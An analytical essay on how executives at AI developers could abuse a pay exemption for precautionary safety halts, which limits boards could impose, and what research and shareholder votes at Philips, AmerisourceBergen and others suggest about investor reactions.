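An executive could invent a halt, prolong one or exaggerate its cost to collect shares that the company's results did not justify. A board could prevent most of this by limiting adjusted revenue to what the company had forecast before the halt, subtracting delayed sales when they arrive, and holding the shares back for a year. Researchers have found that boards often adjust results when they set executives' pay, but disagree about how much of this is abuse. Very strict limits could cost shareholders more than the abuse does, because an executive who doubts that a halt will qualify for the exemption may not order it.

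| Abuse | Main limit | How the limit could hurt an honest executive |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an ordinary delay a safety halt | Launch plans and engineering records from before the halt | Poor records could disqualify a genuine halt |
| Prolonging a halt | Written conditions for resuming, with regular outside checks | A difficult repair may look like stalling |
| Exaggerating the loss | An outside estimate, and a ceiling based on an earlier forecast | A cautious forecast makes the ceiling too low |
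| Halting just before a deadline | An extension in proportion to the halt | A short halt can cause a long fall in the share price |
| Counting delayed sales twice | A deduction when the sales arrive | The committee may deduct sales that the halt didn't delay |
| Neglecting prevention | A smaller award for careless work, whether or not the executive halts | A halt may expose the carelessness |

### Inventing a halt

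Suppose the example company is heading for revenue of $49 billion, short of the chief executive's $50 billion target. The chief executive orders an unnecessary halt, which costs $2 billion in revenue and lowers the share price from $500 to $450. An accurate add-back would only raise adjusted revenue to $49 billion. But if the chief executive persuades the committee that the halt cost $3 billion, adjusted revenue reaches $50 billion and the 1 million shares vest.

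Without the false halt, the chief executive would have had 2 million shares worth $1 billion. They now have 3 million worth $1.35 billion, a gain of $350 million, while the company has lost $50 billion in value.

A chief executive who owned 20 million shares wouldn't call a false halt for the money, because they would lose $1 billion on those shares to gain $450 million from the award. At these prices, a false halt is profitable only for someone who owns fewer than 9 million shares. But the exemption also does the most good for executives whose awards are large compared with their shareholdings, so a board that offered it only to founders to prevent abuse would leave out the executives it helps most.

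It would be easier to relabel a delay that was going to happen anyway as a safety halt. The company might be on course for $52 billion when it finds that its new model is worse than a competitor's and needs another 60 days of work. The delay would cost about $2.7 billion and cause the company to miss its target. Tests of an advanced model usually turn up something worrying, so the chief executive could cite one of those results as the reason for the 60-day delay.

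The draft definition excludes days on which another cause would have delayed the system. To apply it, the safety committee would need the engineers' schedules, performance scores and lists of unfinished work from before the safety concern arose. It should also talk to the engineers without the chief executive present. Publishing the reason for the halt would also let employees and outside researchers point out if it was false.

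The exemption would also make revenue targets easier to manipulate. Bennett and colleagues found that companies often narrowly beat their pay goals for profit and earnings per share, but not for sales. In a later summary, they suggested that a shortfall in sales is harder to make up than a shortfall in profit. With an add-back, a committee could raise the revenue figure by $1 billion without the company selling anything more.

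### Prolonging a halt

An executive can gain from a longer halt if forecast sales are higher than actual sales would have been. Suppose the company forecast that a new model would bring in $40 million a day, but a competitor releases something better during the halt, so the model would now bring in only $15 million a day. If the committee kept using the original forecast, another 30 days of halt would add $750 million more to adjusted revenue than resuming would.

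The committee's own estimate should therefore reflect demand during the halt as well as how demand looked beforehand. Because the earlier model clause uses the lower of the forecast and the committee's estimate, this would remove most of the gain.

Under the draft definition, protection ends 14 days after the company meets the written conditions for resuming. An executive could still prolong the protection by delaying the tests that would show the conditions had been met. An outside evaluator could report each month on whether the work was progressing, and the safety committee could end the protection if the company had stopped trying. The committee would have to be careful, because a team that makes no progress for a month may be stalling or may have a very hard problem.

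### Exaggerating the loss

In the original example, raising the estimated loss from $1.9 billion to $2 billion would be worth $450 million to the chief executive. The sliding scale described earlier would remove most, but not all, of this temptation.

The model clause caps the add-back at 10% of the target, which is $5 billion here. That limits how much a committee can excuse, but it wouldn't have stopped the false halt, which needed an add-back of only $3 billion. A better rule would cap the adjusted total at the latest full-year forecast the board received before the company discovered the danger. In the false halt, that forecast was $49 billion, so the committee couldn't have certified that the company met its $50 billion target. In the original example, the forecast was $52 billion, so the award would still vest.

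The board would need new forecasts at least every quarter, so that a chief executive whose sales were slipping couldn't rely on an old, optimistic one. The committee should also check whether the company used the same forecast to order chips and plan hiring, because an inflated forecast would then have cost it money. Some companies forecast cautiously so that they can beat their own figures. The ceiling would be unfair to their executives unless the board also asked for a realistic forecast.

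The committee, rather than management, should choose the firm that makes the outside estimate and pay it a fixed fee. If possible, the firm should do the work without knowing the target, because its staff could tell which answer the chief executive wants if they knew the company was $2 billion short.

### Halting just before a deadline

An accurate add-back restores only the sales that the halt prevented, so it doesn't reward executives for timing a halt well. But a clock extension can be valuable to them even if the halt is measured correctly.

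The model clause leaves a serious loophole because it extends the deadline for a market-value target by the length of the halt plus six months. Suppose the chief executive needs the company to be worth $550 billion by 31 December, and on 30 December it is worth $500 billion. A one-day halt would add six months. If the share price moved at random, with a typical annual swing of 40%, the company would have roughly a two-in-three chance of reaching $550 billion at some point in those months, compared with almost no chance without the halt.

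The board could close the loophole by limiting the total extension to three times the length of the halt. A one-day halt would then allow a three-day extension, while a 90-day halt would still allow 270 days. The limit would be harsh if a one-week halt frightened investors and lowered the share price for half a year, but the fall would probably have more to do with the danger that prompted the halt than with the week of lost sales, and the exemption isn't meant to cover that danger.

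### Counting delayed sales twice

A halt late in the year can delay sales until the next year. The model clause already leaves out sales delayed within the same year, but not these.

In the original example, the halt reduced revenue by $4 billion. Suppose customers who had been waiting for the model buy it the following year, so that $3 billion comes back and only $1 billion is permanently lost. Those delayed sales raise second-year revenue from $58 billion to $61 billion. The chief executive has another award, with a revenue target of $60 billion for that year.

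| Revenue | No halt | Reported | With add-back | With add-back and later deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $52 billion | $48 billion | $52 billion | $52 billion |
| Second year | $58 billion | $61 billion | $61 billion | $58 billion |
| Two-year total | $110 billion | $109 billion | $113 billion | $110 billion |

If the committee adds back the $3 billion and makes no later correction, the same money helps the chief executive meet both targets. The two-year total becomes $113 billion, which is more than the company earned and more than it would have earned without the halt. The committee should therefore subtract the $3 billion from the second year's revenue. That leaves $58 billion, and the second award lapses, as it would have without the halt.

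The committee shouldn't correct the first year instead. Cutting the add-back to $1 billion would bring that year's revenue to only $49 billion, and the chief executive would lose the first award because of the halt.

The deduction would be wrong if the committee had already allowed for the $3 billion in delayed sales, for example by raising the second target to $63 billion, because it would penalise the chief executive twice. A single target covering several years needs a different correction. If the $3 billion arrives before the period ends, total revenue already includes it, so the committee should add back only the missing $1 billion.

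A new chief executive should face the same deduction, since otherwise they would benefit from sales that their predecessor's award had already counted.

The company could identify some delayed sales from its contracts, for example when a customer agreed to buy in May but didn't sign until January. This would be much harder with millions of individual subscribers. For sales the company can't trace, the delay forecast could include an estimate of the share of lost sales that would return, such as 75%.

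### Neglecting prevention

The exemption weakens the chief executive's reason to prevent dangers, so a board might refuse it whenever management was at fault. A careless chief executive would then be better off halting only if the chance of an accident were above 60%, compared with 15% under the exemption.

Suppose the board instead took away 200,000 of the 1 million shares for careless work, whether or not the chief executive ordered a halt. If the carelessness were certain to be discovered even without a halt or an accident, the chief executive would be better off financially by halting when the chance of an accident was above 16%. If only a halt or an accident would expose it, the threshold would be 24%. Either way, the chief executive would have a much stronger reason to halt than if they lost the whole exemption.

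A board should deny the whole exemption only when an executive deliberately created or hid the danger. The award agreement should define carelessness, for example as skipping a required test or ignoring a written warning. Almost any danger looks preventable afterwards, and executives who expected to be blamed for every one would gain little from the exemption.

### Do executives benefit unfairly from similar adjustments?

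Economists have studied for decades whether boards separate an executive's work from events outside the executive's control. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in a 2001 article, started from this equation:

Company performance = executive's actions + (sensitivity × observable luck) + noise

Boards appear to reward executives for luck as well as for their actions. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that energy executives earned more when oil prices were high, and called this "pay for luck". Davis and Hausman (2020) tested the idea again in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, using 24 years of data from 78 American oil and gas companies. A 10% rise in the oil price was associated with a 2% rise in executives' pay, or $200,000 for someone who earned $10 million. The effect was larger at companies with more insiders on the board, and pay rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they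 went down.

The last finding matters most for a safety-halt exemption, which protects executives from one kind of bad outcome without reducing their reward for good ones. Garvey and Milbourn (2003), in *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation*, had found the same pattern across industries. Using industry performance to measure a company's luck, they estimated that the average executive's pay fell 25% less from bad luck than it rose from good luck. In the version published in 2006, chief executives gained 79 cents for every $1,000 that good luck added to the company's value and lost 60 cents for every $1,000 that bad luck took away.

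Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, challenged this finding. They used data on American chief executives from 1992 to 2014 and ran 205 versions of the analysis, varying details such as how they measured luck and pay. Fewer than 2% showed significantly more reward for good luck than penalty for bad luck. When they copied Garvey and Milbourn's method, the gap shrank to 40 cents against 36. It vanished in the years after 2001 and when they left out the largest 1% of companies each year.

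AI developers could easily belong to that 1%, but the finding is weak evidence that their boards would favour executives. Garvey and Milbourn measured luck in dollars, so a few giant companies could dominate the result. Daniel and colleagues still found that pay responded to luck, by about $13,000 for each percentage point of share return, but it fell with bad luck as well as rising with good luck.

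More recent work again finds an asymmetry, but in a different form. *Long-Term Pay for Performance* (Jain, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2025) added up what chief executives actually received over their whole time in the job. Those who outperformed their peers earned much more, but those who underperformed did not earn correspondingly less, because boards gave them extra shares. The underperformers were, however, more likely to lose their jobs.

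A board could get around every limit on the exemption by granting the chief executive new shares. The committee could do this a few months after refusing to add back a halt's cost, or in addition to adding it back. The award agreement should therefore reduce the shares due under the exemption by the value of any grant that makes up for the same loss. Some committees may police this better than others. CFA Institute (2015) summarised research in which stronger compensation committees did more to stop chief executives from "double-dipping", or being paid both for good luck and for beating their industry.

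To treat good and bad luck the same way, a board would also have to subtract sales the company gained from a competitor's halt. If a competitor stopped selling for 90 days and $2 billion of its business moved to the example company, the chief executive would meet the target partly because the competitor had been careful. These gains would be as hard to estimate as any others, but an executive who wants their pay protected from their own halts has little reason to object to the adjustment.

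### Adjusted profits and higher pay

Adding back lost revenue is similar to calculating the "non-GAAP" profits that many companies publish, which leave out costs that managers describe as temporary. In *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?*, Guest, Kothari and Pozen (2023) studied these adjustments at S&P 500 companies. Where the adjustments raised profit substantially, the chief executive's pay exceeded the expected level by 5–20% of total pay, or about $600,000 to $2.4 million. These companies also had weaker official earnings and share prices than others. A 2017 draft had put the excess at 23%, or $2.7 million, according to FEI Daily.

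Most chief executives in the study didn't receive unusually high pay. Those at companies with small adjustments received no excess pay, although their companies could have used the same method.

Kyung, Ng and Yang (2021), in *Does the use of non-GAAP earnings in compensation contracts lead to excessive CEO compensation?*, studied S&P 500 pay contracts between 2006 and 2013 and reached a more favourable conclusion, that boards were mostly trying to keep and motivate good executives. Cash pay was higher at companies that used adjusted earnings, but mainly where the chief executive was especially talented. Cash pay also followed performance more closely after companies adopted the adjusted measures.

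These studies report correlations, which don't establish intent. A company that had a bad year because of an inherited lawsuit might exclude the cost from its profit and pay more to keep a chief executive it still trusted. The adjustment and the high pay would then appear together without any abuse. Oil companies may pay more when prices are high because competitors are trying to hire their executives. Davis and Hausman acknowledged in an article for VoxEU that the companies may instead be failing to filter out the effect of the oil price. Guest and colleagues spoke to several board members and still couldn't tell whether directors were helping to mislead investors or had been misled themselves.

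After a single halt, an adjusted result slightly above the target would be hard to interpret, because the estimate of the halt's effect might be inflated or simply correct. A long record of adjusted results just above their targets would be more suspicious, but AI developers have had far too few halts to provide one. The board would learn more from test results, messages and the order in which people wrote them.

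The research suggests that publishing reasons may not be enough. The companies that Guest and his colleagues suspected of disguising high pay faced no special scrutiny from investors, proxy advisers or the media. Kim and Shin found in *Enhanced Compensation Disclosure and Ex Post Discretionary Adjustments of Realized Performance* that companies often adjust earnings per share after the fact when they set bonuses, and have done so more since the SEC expanded pay disclosure in 2006. Publication would work better if the company put the reported revenue, the add-back and the number of extra shares side by side, so investors didn't have to search for them.

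### Why the standard clawback would miss a false safety claim

The SEC's Rule 10D-1 already requires listed American companies to have a clawback policy. If a company has to correct a material error in its financial statements, it must recover any performance pay that its executive officers wouldn't have received on the corrected figures. This applies to the three financial years before the correction became necessary, even if the executive did nothing wrong.

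A false safety claim wouldn't trigger this rule, because it wouldn't make the accounts wrong. The example company's financial statements correctly report $48 billion in revenue, and the false $4 billion add-back appears only in the committee's calculation. The rule would apply if the company later found that its true revenue had been $45.5 billion. Adjusted revenue would then fall to $49.5 billion, and the company would have to recover the shares because of the accounting error, even if the halt was genuine.

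The company could sue a dishonest executive for fraud, but that would be slow and uncertain. A separate clawback in the award agreement would be better. It would require an executive who knowingly gave false evidence about the danger, the planned launch date or the loss to return the shares, or their value when they vested. Directors who approved the exemption may not want to admit that someone deceived them, so the agreement should require an outside law firm to investigate any credible complaint.

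The clawback shouldn't apply just because the danger turned out to be smaller than it looked. Some justified halts will prove unnecessary, and an executive who had to return $450 million after a false alarm would have a strong reason to ignore uncertain warnings.

Even a well-written clawback is hard to enforce once the executive has sold the shares, paid tax and spent the money. Withholding the shares for another year would be much easier. By then, the company would also know how many of the delayed sales it had recovered, and employees would have had time to report a false claim.

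The one-year wait would make the shares worth less to an honest executive. If the example chief executive discounted later pay at 10% a year, shares worth $450 million would be worth about $409 million to them. Their loss from halting would rise from $150 million to $191 million, and halting would leave them better off financially if the chance of an accident exceeded 19%, close to the 20% at which shareholders would want a halt. The executive could also lose the job during that year, in which case the shares should still vest unless the company dismissed the executive for misconduct.

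### How strict should the limits be?

The chief executive will be as willing to halt as an ordinary shareholder only if the expected loss from halting is at most $200 million. Without the one-year wait, this requires about an 89% chance of getting the exemption.

Several reasonable limits together could easily reduce the chance below that. Suppose the executive must pass separate tests on the reason for the halt, the size of the loss and their own conduct, and an honest executive expects to pass each one 85% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all three falls to 61%. The executive would then gain from halting only if the risk of an accident were above 32%.

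At a 30% risk, this executive would carry on, but shareholders would want a halt because carrying on would cost them an expected $75 billion and halting would cost them $50 billion. The $25 billion difference would pay for about 55 false awards of $450 million each. A board should therefore accept some risk of paying for a mislabelled delay, which costs the company little more than the shares. It should be much stricter about needless halts, which also cost it sales.

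The forecast ceiling, the deduction for delayed sales and the limit on extensions suit this purpose well, because an executive can largely work out their effect before ordering a halt. Decisions about fault and honesty are harder to predict, so the agreement should confine them to serious cases. A board could add these terms to the earlier model clause:

Adjusted revenue may not exceed the last full-year forecast the board received before the company discovered the risk. If the committee credits sales that the halt delayed, it will subtract them when they come in, unless it allowed for them in the later target. An extension may last at most three times as long as the halt. Shares earned through the exemption will vest one year after the committee's decision, even if the executive has left, unless the company dismissed the executive for misconduct. An executive who knowingly gives false evidence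 about the risk, the planned date or the loss must return the shares or their value at vesting. Any other award that makes up for the same loss will reduce the number of shares due.

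## Why would investors object, and how have they voted on similar exclusions?

Investors would object mainly that the exemption would pay executives for results the company never achieved. Many have voted against similar adjustments. At Philips, a Dutch medical technology company, 79% of votes were cast against the pay report for 2021, after the board added back some of the sales lost to component shortages. At AmerisourceBergen, an American drug distributor, 48% opposed executives' pay after the board left a $6.6 billion opioid charge out of the results. Neither adjustment covered a precautionary halt, so the votes are only a rough guide to how investors would vote on one. At Anthropic, and almost certainly at SpaceX, the founders have enough votes to approve executive pay without anyone else's support.

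### The main objections and replies

In the example, the halt takes $50 billion off the company's value and the chief executive still receives 1 million shares. Shareholders could object that they bear a loss the executive escapes. But the shares are worth $450 each instead of $500, so the chief executive loses 10%, as other shareholders do. A cash bonus, however, keeps its value when the share price falls, so a board could apply the exemption to share awards but not to the annual bonus.

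The award costs the other shareholders little. The company has 1 billion shares, so issuing another million dilutes their holdings by about 0.1%. A shareholder with 1,000 shares loses $50,000 from the halt and roughly another $450 from the exemption.

The possible benefit to shareholders is much larger than the award. If the chance of an accident is 40%, a halt saves them an expected $50 billion, after subtracting its own cost. A $450 million award is 0.9% of that, so the exemption would pay for itself if it led to one extra halt in about 110 such situations, even if the executive received the award in all of them. The argument is weaker for Elon Musk's Tesla award, in which a single tranche could be worth about 1% of the company.

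Investors might also say that the board is **rewarding failure**, since a well-run developer wouldn't have built a dangerous model. The board could answer that it will reduce the award for careless work whether or not the executive orders a halt. But investors would have to trust the directors to do so, and directors don't always use such powers.

**The estimate of lost revenue is hard to check.** It would help if the board published its calculation and based it on a forecast made before the halt, but investors at Philips challenged an estimate backed by better evidence than most AI developers could offer.

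The exemption might also **encourage halts that cost shareholders more than they save**. In the example, the chief executive gains from halting when the chance of an accident is above 15%, but shareholders gain only above 20%. At 17%, a halt costs shareholders $50 billion and prevents an expected loss of $42.5 billion.

The objection is right for someone who owns only this company's shares, but most large investors own shares in many companies. Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion in the example company and $19 billion in others. The halt costs it $100 million. An accident would cost it $500 million on the example company, and another $380 million if it also lowered the other shares by 2%. The fund would then want a halt at any risk above 11%, so it would find the chief executive slightly too reluctant to halt. (The 2% is an assumption, and the halt itself could hurt companies that depend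 on the model.)

Finally, investors who dislike the exemption can decline to buy the shares if they know about it in time. A developer that hasn't listed yet could describe it in its prospectus. It is too late for Anthropic and SpaceX to do that, and people who bought shares in their offerings could fairly complain that the terms had changed.

### What Philips adjusted

In the first half of 2021, Philips began a voluntary recall of breathing devices because foam inside them could degrade. In its *Questions & Answers submitted for the Annual General Meeting of Shareholders 2022* (2022), the company told investors that it had limited information at the time and assumed the worst case for patients' health. That makes the recall fairly similar to a safety halt. Philips may also have been at fault, since American inspectors observed that managers at the subsidiary responsible had known of possible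 foam problems by January 2020.

According to Philips' *Annual Report 2021*, the board counted the recall's lost sales and costs in full against executives' bonuses and share awards.

The board did adjust for shortages of electronic components, which it considered beyond the company's control. It estimated that the shortages had reduced the year's sales by €498 million, based on confirmed orders that Philips couldn't deliver on time. It added back 50% of the effect when calculating bonuses and 75% when calculating the 2019 share award.

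| Measure | Without the shortage adjustment | Result the board used | Minimum for any payout | Payout for this measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales growth (bonus) | −1.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 57.5% of target |
| Earnings per share (share award) | €1.16 | €1.43 | €1.31 | 76% of target |

Each adjustment raised a result from below the minimum to above it. Executives earned no shares for the share award's other measure, shareholder return, because Philips ranked 16th of 20 companies. Without the adjustment, they would have received no shares from the award.

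The chief executive, Frans van Houten, received a bonus of €850,915, or 64% of its target, and 38% of his target number of shares. His total pay was still less than half of the previous year's. VEB (2022), the Dutch investors' association, valued the bonus and shares at €1.8 million in total and calculated that they would have come to about €400,000 under the original rules, almost exactly what he earned for individual goals such as customer satisfaction. VEB called the adjustment creative bookkeeping.

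An AI developer's board should expect the same accusation if its add-back turns a missed target into a met one, as it does in the example. A sliding scale would make the effect less obvious, but Philips already paid on a scale, and the jump in payout came at the bottom of it.

### Was the Philips vote about the recall?

Philips (2022) reported 79.38% of votes against its pay report and 20.62% in favour. Shareholders were probably objecting more to the shortage adjustment than to the recall, though anger over the recall must have added to the opposition.

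Investors criticised the shortage adjustment in questions submitted before the meeting. NN Investment Partners and APG Asset Management asked whether the auditor had checked it. Philips replied that the adjustment was unrelated to the audited accounts, and that the auditor had confirmed only that the pay report contained the information Dutch law requires.

VEB asked how the shortages could be beyond management's control if van Houten was now signing more long-term agreements with suppliers. It also thought the 50% and 75% figures looked arbitrary. Philips answered that the share award tested earnings only in the last of its three years, so the shortages would have affected the award disproportionately. On the recall, investors asked about safety, cost and what managers had known, not about pay.

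*Philips shareholders vote overwhelmingly to reject bonus for CEO* (DutchNews.nl, 2022) reports that several large shareholders had announced they would vote against the bonus because of both the delivery problems and the breathing devices. At the meeting, VEB asked van Houten to give the bonus back, citing the uncertainty facing patients and a €20 billion fall in the company's market value, but he refused.

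After the vote, Paul Stoffels, chair of Philips's pay committee, talked to 13 large shareholders who held about 45% of the shares. According to Philips, most accepted that a board must sometimes adjust pay, but they objected to adjusting it for top executives after a year that had hurt shareholders. They understood why the board had made the same adjustments for other employees, whom the company needed to keep.

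That distinction could be useful to an AI developer. Investors would probably object less to an exemption for researchers and product managers than to one for the chief executive, and these employees may be the first to find a danger. But such an exemption would not change the incentives of the person who usually decides whether to halt.

Philips stopped automatically applying the same adjustments to everyone. From 2022 it also based its profit target on an adjusted figure it already published, with a defined list of adjustments. The executives then in office waived €236,957 in bonuses and €188,994 in shares for 2022. Van Houten, who had stepped down as chief executive in October, kept a bonus of €208,370, according to MedTech Dive.

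In 2023, 94.78% of votes approved Philips' pay report, according to the company's *Voting results and resolutions 2023 Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2023). Shareholders were still unhappy about the recall and the company's performance, and MedTech Dive reported that they refused to discharge the management board. In a discharge vote, Dutch shareholders decide whether to release managers from liability for the year.

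### How investors reacted when companies excluded opioid costs

AmerisourceBergen recorded a $6.6 billion charge in 2020, after agreeing in principle to settle thousands of claims over its distribution of opioid painkillers. Excluding this charge and other items turned a loss of $16.65 a share into an adjusted profit of $7.90. Executives' bonuses paid out at 127% of target and their performance shares at 186%. The chief executive, Steve Collis, received a bonus of about $2.5 million and performance shares worth about $10 million.

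These figures come from a letter by Wooden and Magaziner (2021), the state treasurers of Connecticut and Rhode Island, who urged other shareholders to vote against AmerisourceBergen's executive pay. Companies often justify excluding legal costs by saying that earlier managers caused them. The treasurers replied that Collis had run the company for a decade. They also noted that the compensation committee could have cut the bonus to zero.

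ISS and Glass Lewis both recommended voting against Collis's pay, a rare step, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Shareholders approved it by 52% to 48%. In earlier years it had routinely won at least 90% of the vote.

The two largest fund managers among the shareholders disagreed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vanguard and BlackRock split in a close vote on CEO pay* (2021) reports that Vanguard supported the pay because it was in line with investors' returns and with pay at other companies. BlackRock voted against the pay and against re-electing the compensation committee's three members. It wanted "a robust explanation" of why the committee had not used its discretion to reduce Collis's payout.

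BlackRock's position suggests that writing an exemption in advance may not spare a board from investor objections. AmerisourceBergen defined its pay measures to exclude litigation charges, according to a shareholder proposal in its 2022 proxy statement. BlackRock still expected the committee to consider overriding the result. Investors could demand the same of an AI developer after a halt. The mandatory wording in the earlier model clause would prevent the committee from agreeing, which would protect the executive but leave the directors to deal with shareholders' objections.

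The proposal would have limited such exclusions without banning them. The committee could still have excluded a charge when it considered this to be in shareholders' interests, preferably with a full explanation. A board could try to meet that test by explaining why shareholders benefit from an executive who is willing to order a safety halt.

A similar dispute at Cardinal Health, another drug distributor, led to a change in pay. In November 2020, 38% of votes opposed its executives' pay after it had excluded a $5.6 billion opioid settlement. The following September, Hammerand (2021) reported in *Cardinal Health docks executive bonuses over opioid costs* that the board had reduced the bonuses of the chief executive and four others because of the litigation, after pressure from investors. At Johnson & Johnson, a majority voted in 2020 for the board to investigate and report on opioid risks,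 according to the Connecticut Office of the Treasurer (2021), though that vote concerned disclosure rather than pay.

### Changes to targets during the pandemic

The pandemic made many executives' targets unreachable through no fault of their own. In March 2020, the satellite company Maxar Technologies and the property company Phillips Edison reserved the right to adjust their pay measures for the pandemic's effects, according to Intelligize's *Coronavirus Puts Scrutiny on Executive Compensation*. Glass Lewis warned boards against "trying to make executives whole at even further expense to shareholders". It predicted that shareholders would certainly reject such proposals and remove the boards responsible.

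Glass Lewis was too confident, at least about the directors. Stoffels, who had chaired the Philips committee that made the unpopular adjustment, was re-elected at the same meeting with 90.66% of the vote.

VEB found that many Dutch boards used their discretion over bonuses for 2021 because of lockdowns and supply problems. At five companies, a majority of shareholder votes went against the pay report, including 60% at the bicycle maker Accell. VEB accused Accell, Philips and the paint company AkzoNobel of tampering with the rules so that they could still pay bonuses.

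### Misconduct, outside shocks and precaution

| Source of the loss | Likely effect of excluding it | Example | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged misconduct | Executives have less reason to prevent it | AmerisourceBergen and Cardinal Health | 48% and 38% |
| Outside shock | Pay may be fairer, but the shock happens anyway | Component shortages at Philips | 79%, on the whole pay report |
| Precaution | Executives are more willing to accept the loss | None of these companies excluded such a loss | No direct evidence |

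These votes don't show that investors forgive an outside shock more readily than misconduct. Philips lost its vote heavily after a worldwide shortage that its executives hadn't caused, while AmerisourceBergen narrowly won. Part of the difference comes from Walgreens Boots Alliance, a business partner that owned 27.7% of AmerisourceBergen. Without its shares, an estimated 72% of votes opposed Collis's pay, close to the 79% at Philips.

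Shareholders' own losses may affect their votes more than who was to blame. Philips's share price had more than halved in a year, and its investors complained about the fall when discussing the adjustment. Vanguard defended Collis's pay partly by pointing to AmerisourceBergen's returns. A few votes in two countries can't settle the question, but they suggest an exemption would be least popular after a halt that lowered the share price.

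A board would therefore be unwise to rely on the argument that a halt wasn't the executive's fault. A better argument, which Philips and AmerisourceBergen couldn't make, is that the exemption can change what the executive decides, so shareholders may get something in return.

A real halt may not fit into one category. If Philips had exempted its recall, investors would surely have asked why the subsidiary hadn't acted in January 2020. The earlier draft definition lets a halt qualify even if the company's mistake created the risk, and investors would probably object to this term first. The board would need to show when managers learned of the danger, what they did next and how much of their award they lost for any carelessness.

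### What ISS and Glass Lewis would look at

Glass Lewis would probably treat a waiver granted after a halt more harshly than an exemption written in advance. In 2026 it began scoring companies from 0 to 100 on how well pay matches performance. Foley & Lardner's *ISS and Glass Lewis Executive Compensation Benchmark Policy Updates* lists six tests behind the score, including one for problematic features such as "upward discretion exercised". A committee would clearly be exercising upward discretion if it chose to waive a missed target, but would have a good argument that it wasn't if it applied a mandatory add-back, although it would still have to use judgement to estimate the loss.

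An exemption could lower the score anyway, because other tests compare the chief executive's bonuses and the pay actually received with shareholder return, generally over five years. If the share price fell after a halt and the exemption preserved the award, the gap between pay and returns would widen.

ISS values a new performance award at the target number of shares times the share price on the grant date, according to its *United States Executive Compensation Policies* (2025). If the example company granted the 1 million shares at $400, ISS would record $400 million with or without an exemption, even though the exemption makes the executive more likely to receive the shares.

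ISS also examines pay plans case by case. Its guidance covers adjustments to results separately from changes to incentive programmes already under way, so a board that added an exemption to an existing award might have to defend both the exemption and its timing.

For 2026, ISS expanded its use of official accounting results, adjusted results and economic value added, a measure of profit after the cost of capital. In *ISS and Glass Lewis 2026 Policy Updates*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the pay consultancy CAP advised companies to keep their adjusted figures credible and consistent. An AI developer that added back the cost of its own halts but ignored sales gained from a competitor's halt would have trouble meeting that standard.

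Glass Lewis's own view may soon matter less. It plans to move to customised voting policies in 2027, according to Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025). A pension fund worried about AI accidents could then ask for a policy that favours safety-halt exemptions, and another investor for one that opposes every upward adjustment.

### When founders control the vote

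A say-on-pay vote puts little pressure on a company whose founders hold most of the votes. Anthropic's co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Even if 70% of the remaining votes were cast, all against an exemption, the co-founders would win by 59% to 41%. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its June 2026 offering. The offering will have reduced that percentage, but only an enormous sale of new shares could have ended his majority.

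When large shareholders control much of the vote, the overall result can hide strong opposition from minority shareholders. About 30% of votes went against the 2021 pay report at Universal Music Group, where large shareholders such as Vivendi and Tencent held a comfortable majority. VEB estimated that nearly 90% of the minority shareholders' votes were against it. VEB also reported that three-quarters of the minority at the tank storage company Vopak, where the investment company HAL controls 48%, rejected the board's explanation of its pay decisions.

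Control also protects the directors. Douglas Chia, a corporate governance consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the biggest risk from a bad pay vote may be that shareholders vote out individual directors the following year. Outside investors can't easily do that at Anthropic, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Under the SEC's May 2026 proposal, Anthropic and SpaceX might not have to hold say-on-pay votes for several years.

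ISS will generally recommend voting against directors at companies with unequal voting rights, with some exceptions, according to Akin Gump's *ISS and Glass Lewis Publish 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policies* (2025). If ISS applied this policy to Anthropic or SpaceX, it might oppose their directors regardless of their decisions about pay. Its recommendation would then be weak evidence of what investors thought of an exemption for safety halts.

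The founders' votes are more meaningful if the exemption protects someone who isn't a founder. If it protected a hired head of research, Anthropic's founders would pay for it through their own shares, like other investors, whereas if it protected Dario Amodei, they would be voting on a benefit for a fellow founder.

To learn what outside investors thought, a board could publish the vote result without the founders' shares, much as the Connecticut treasurer's office did with Walgreens's. It could also promise before the vote not to adopt the exemption unless most of those investors supported it. The founders would lose some control, but this would address the complaint that executives and their allies had approved the term for themselves.
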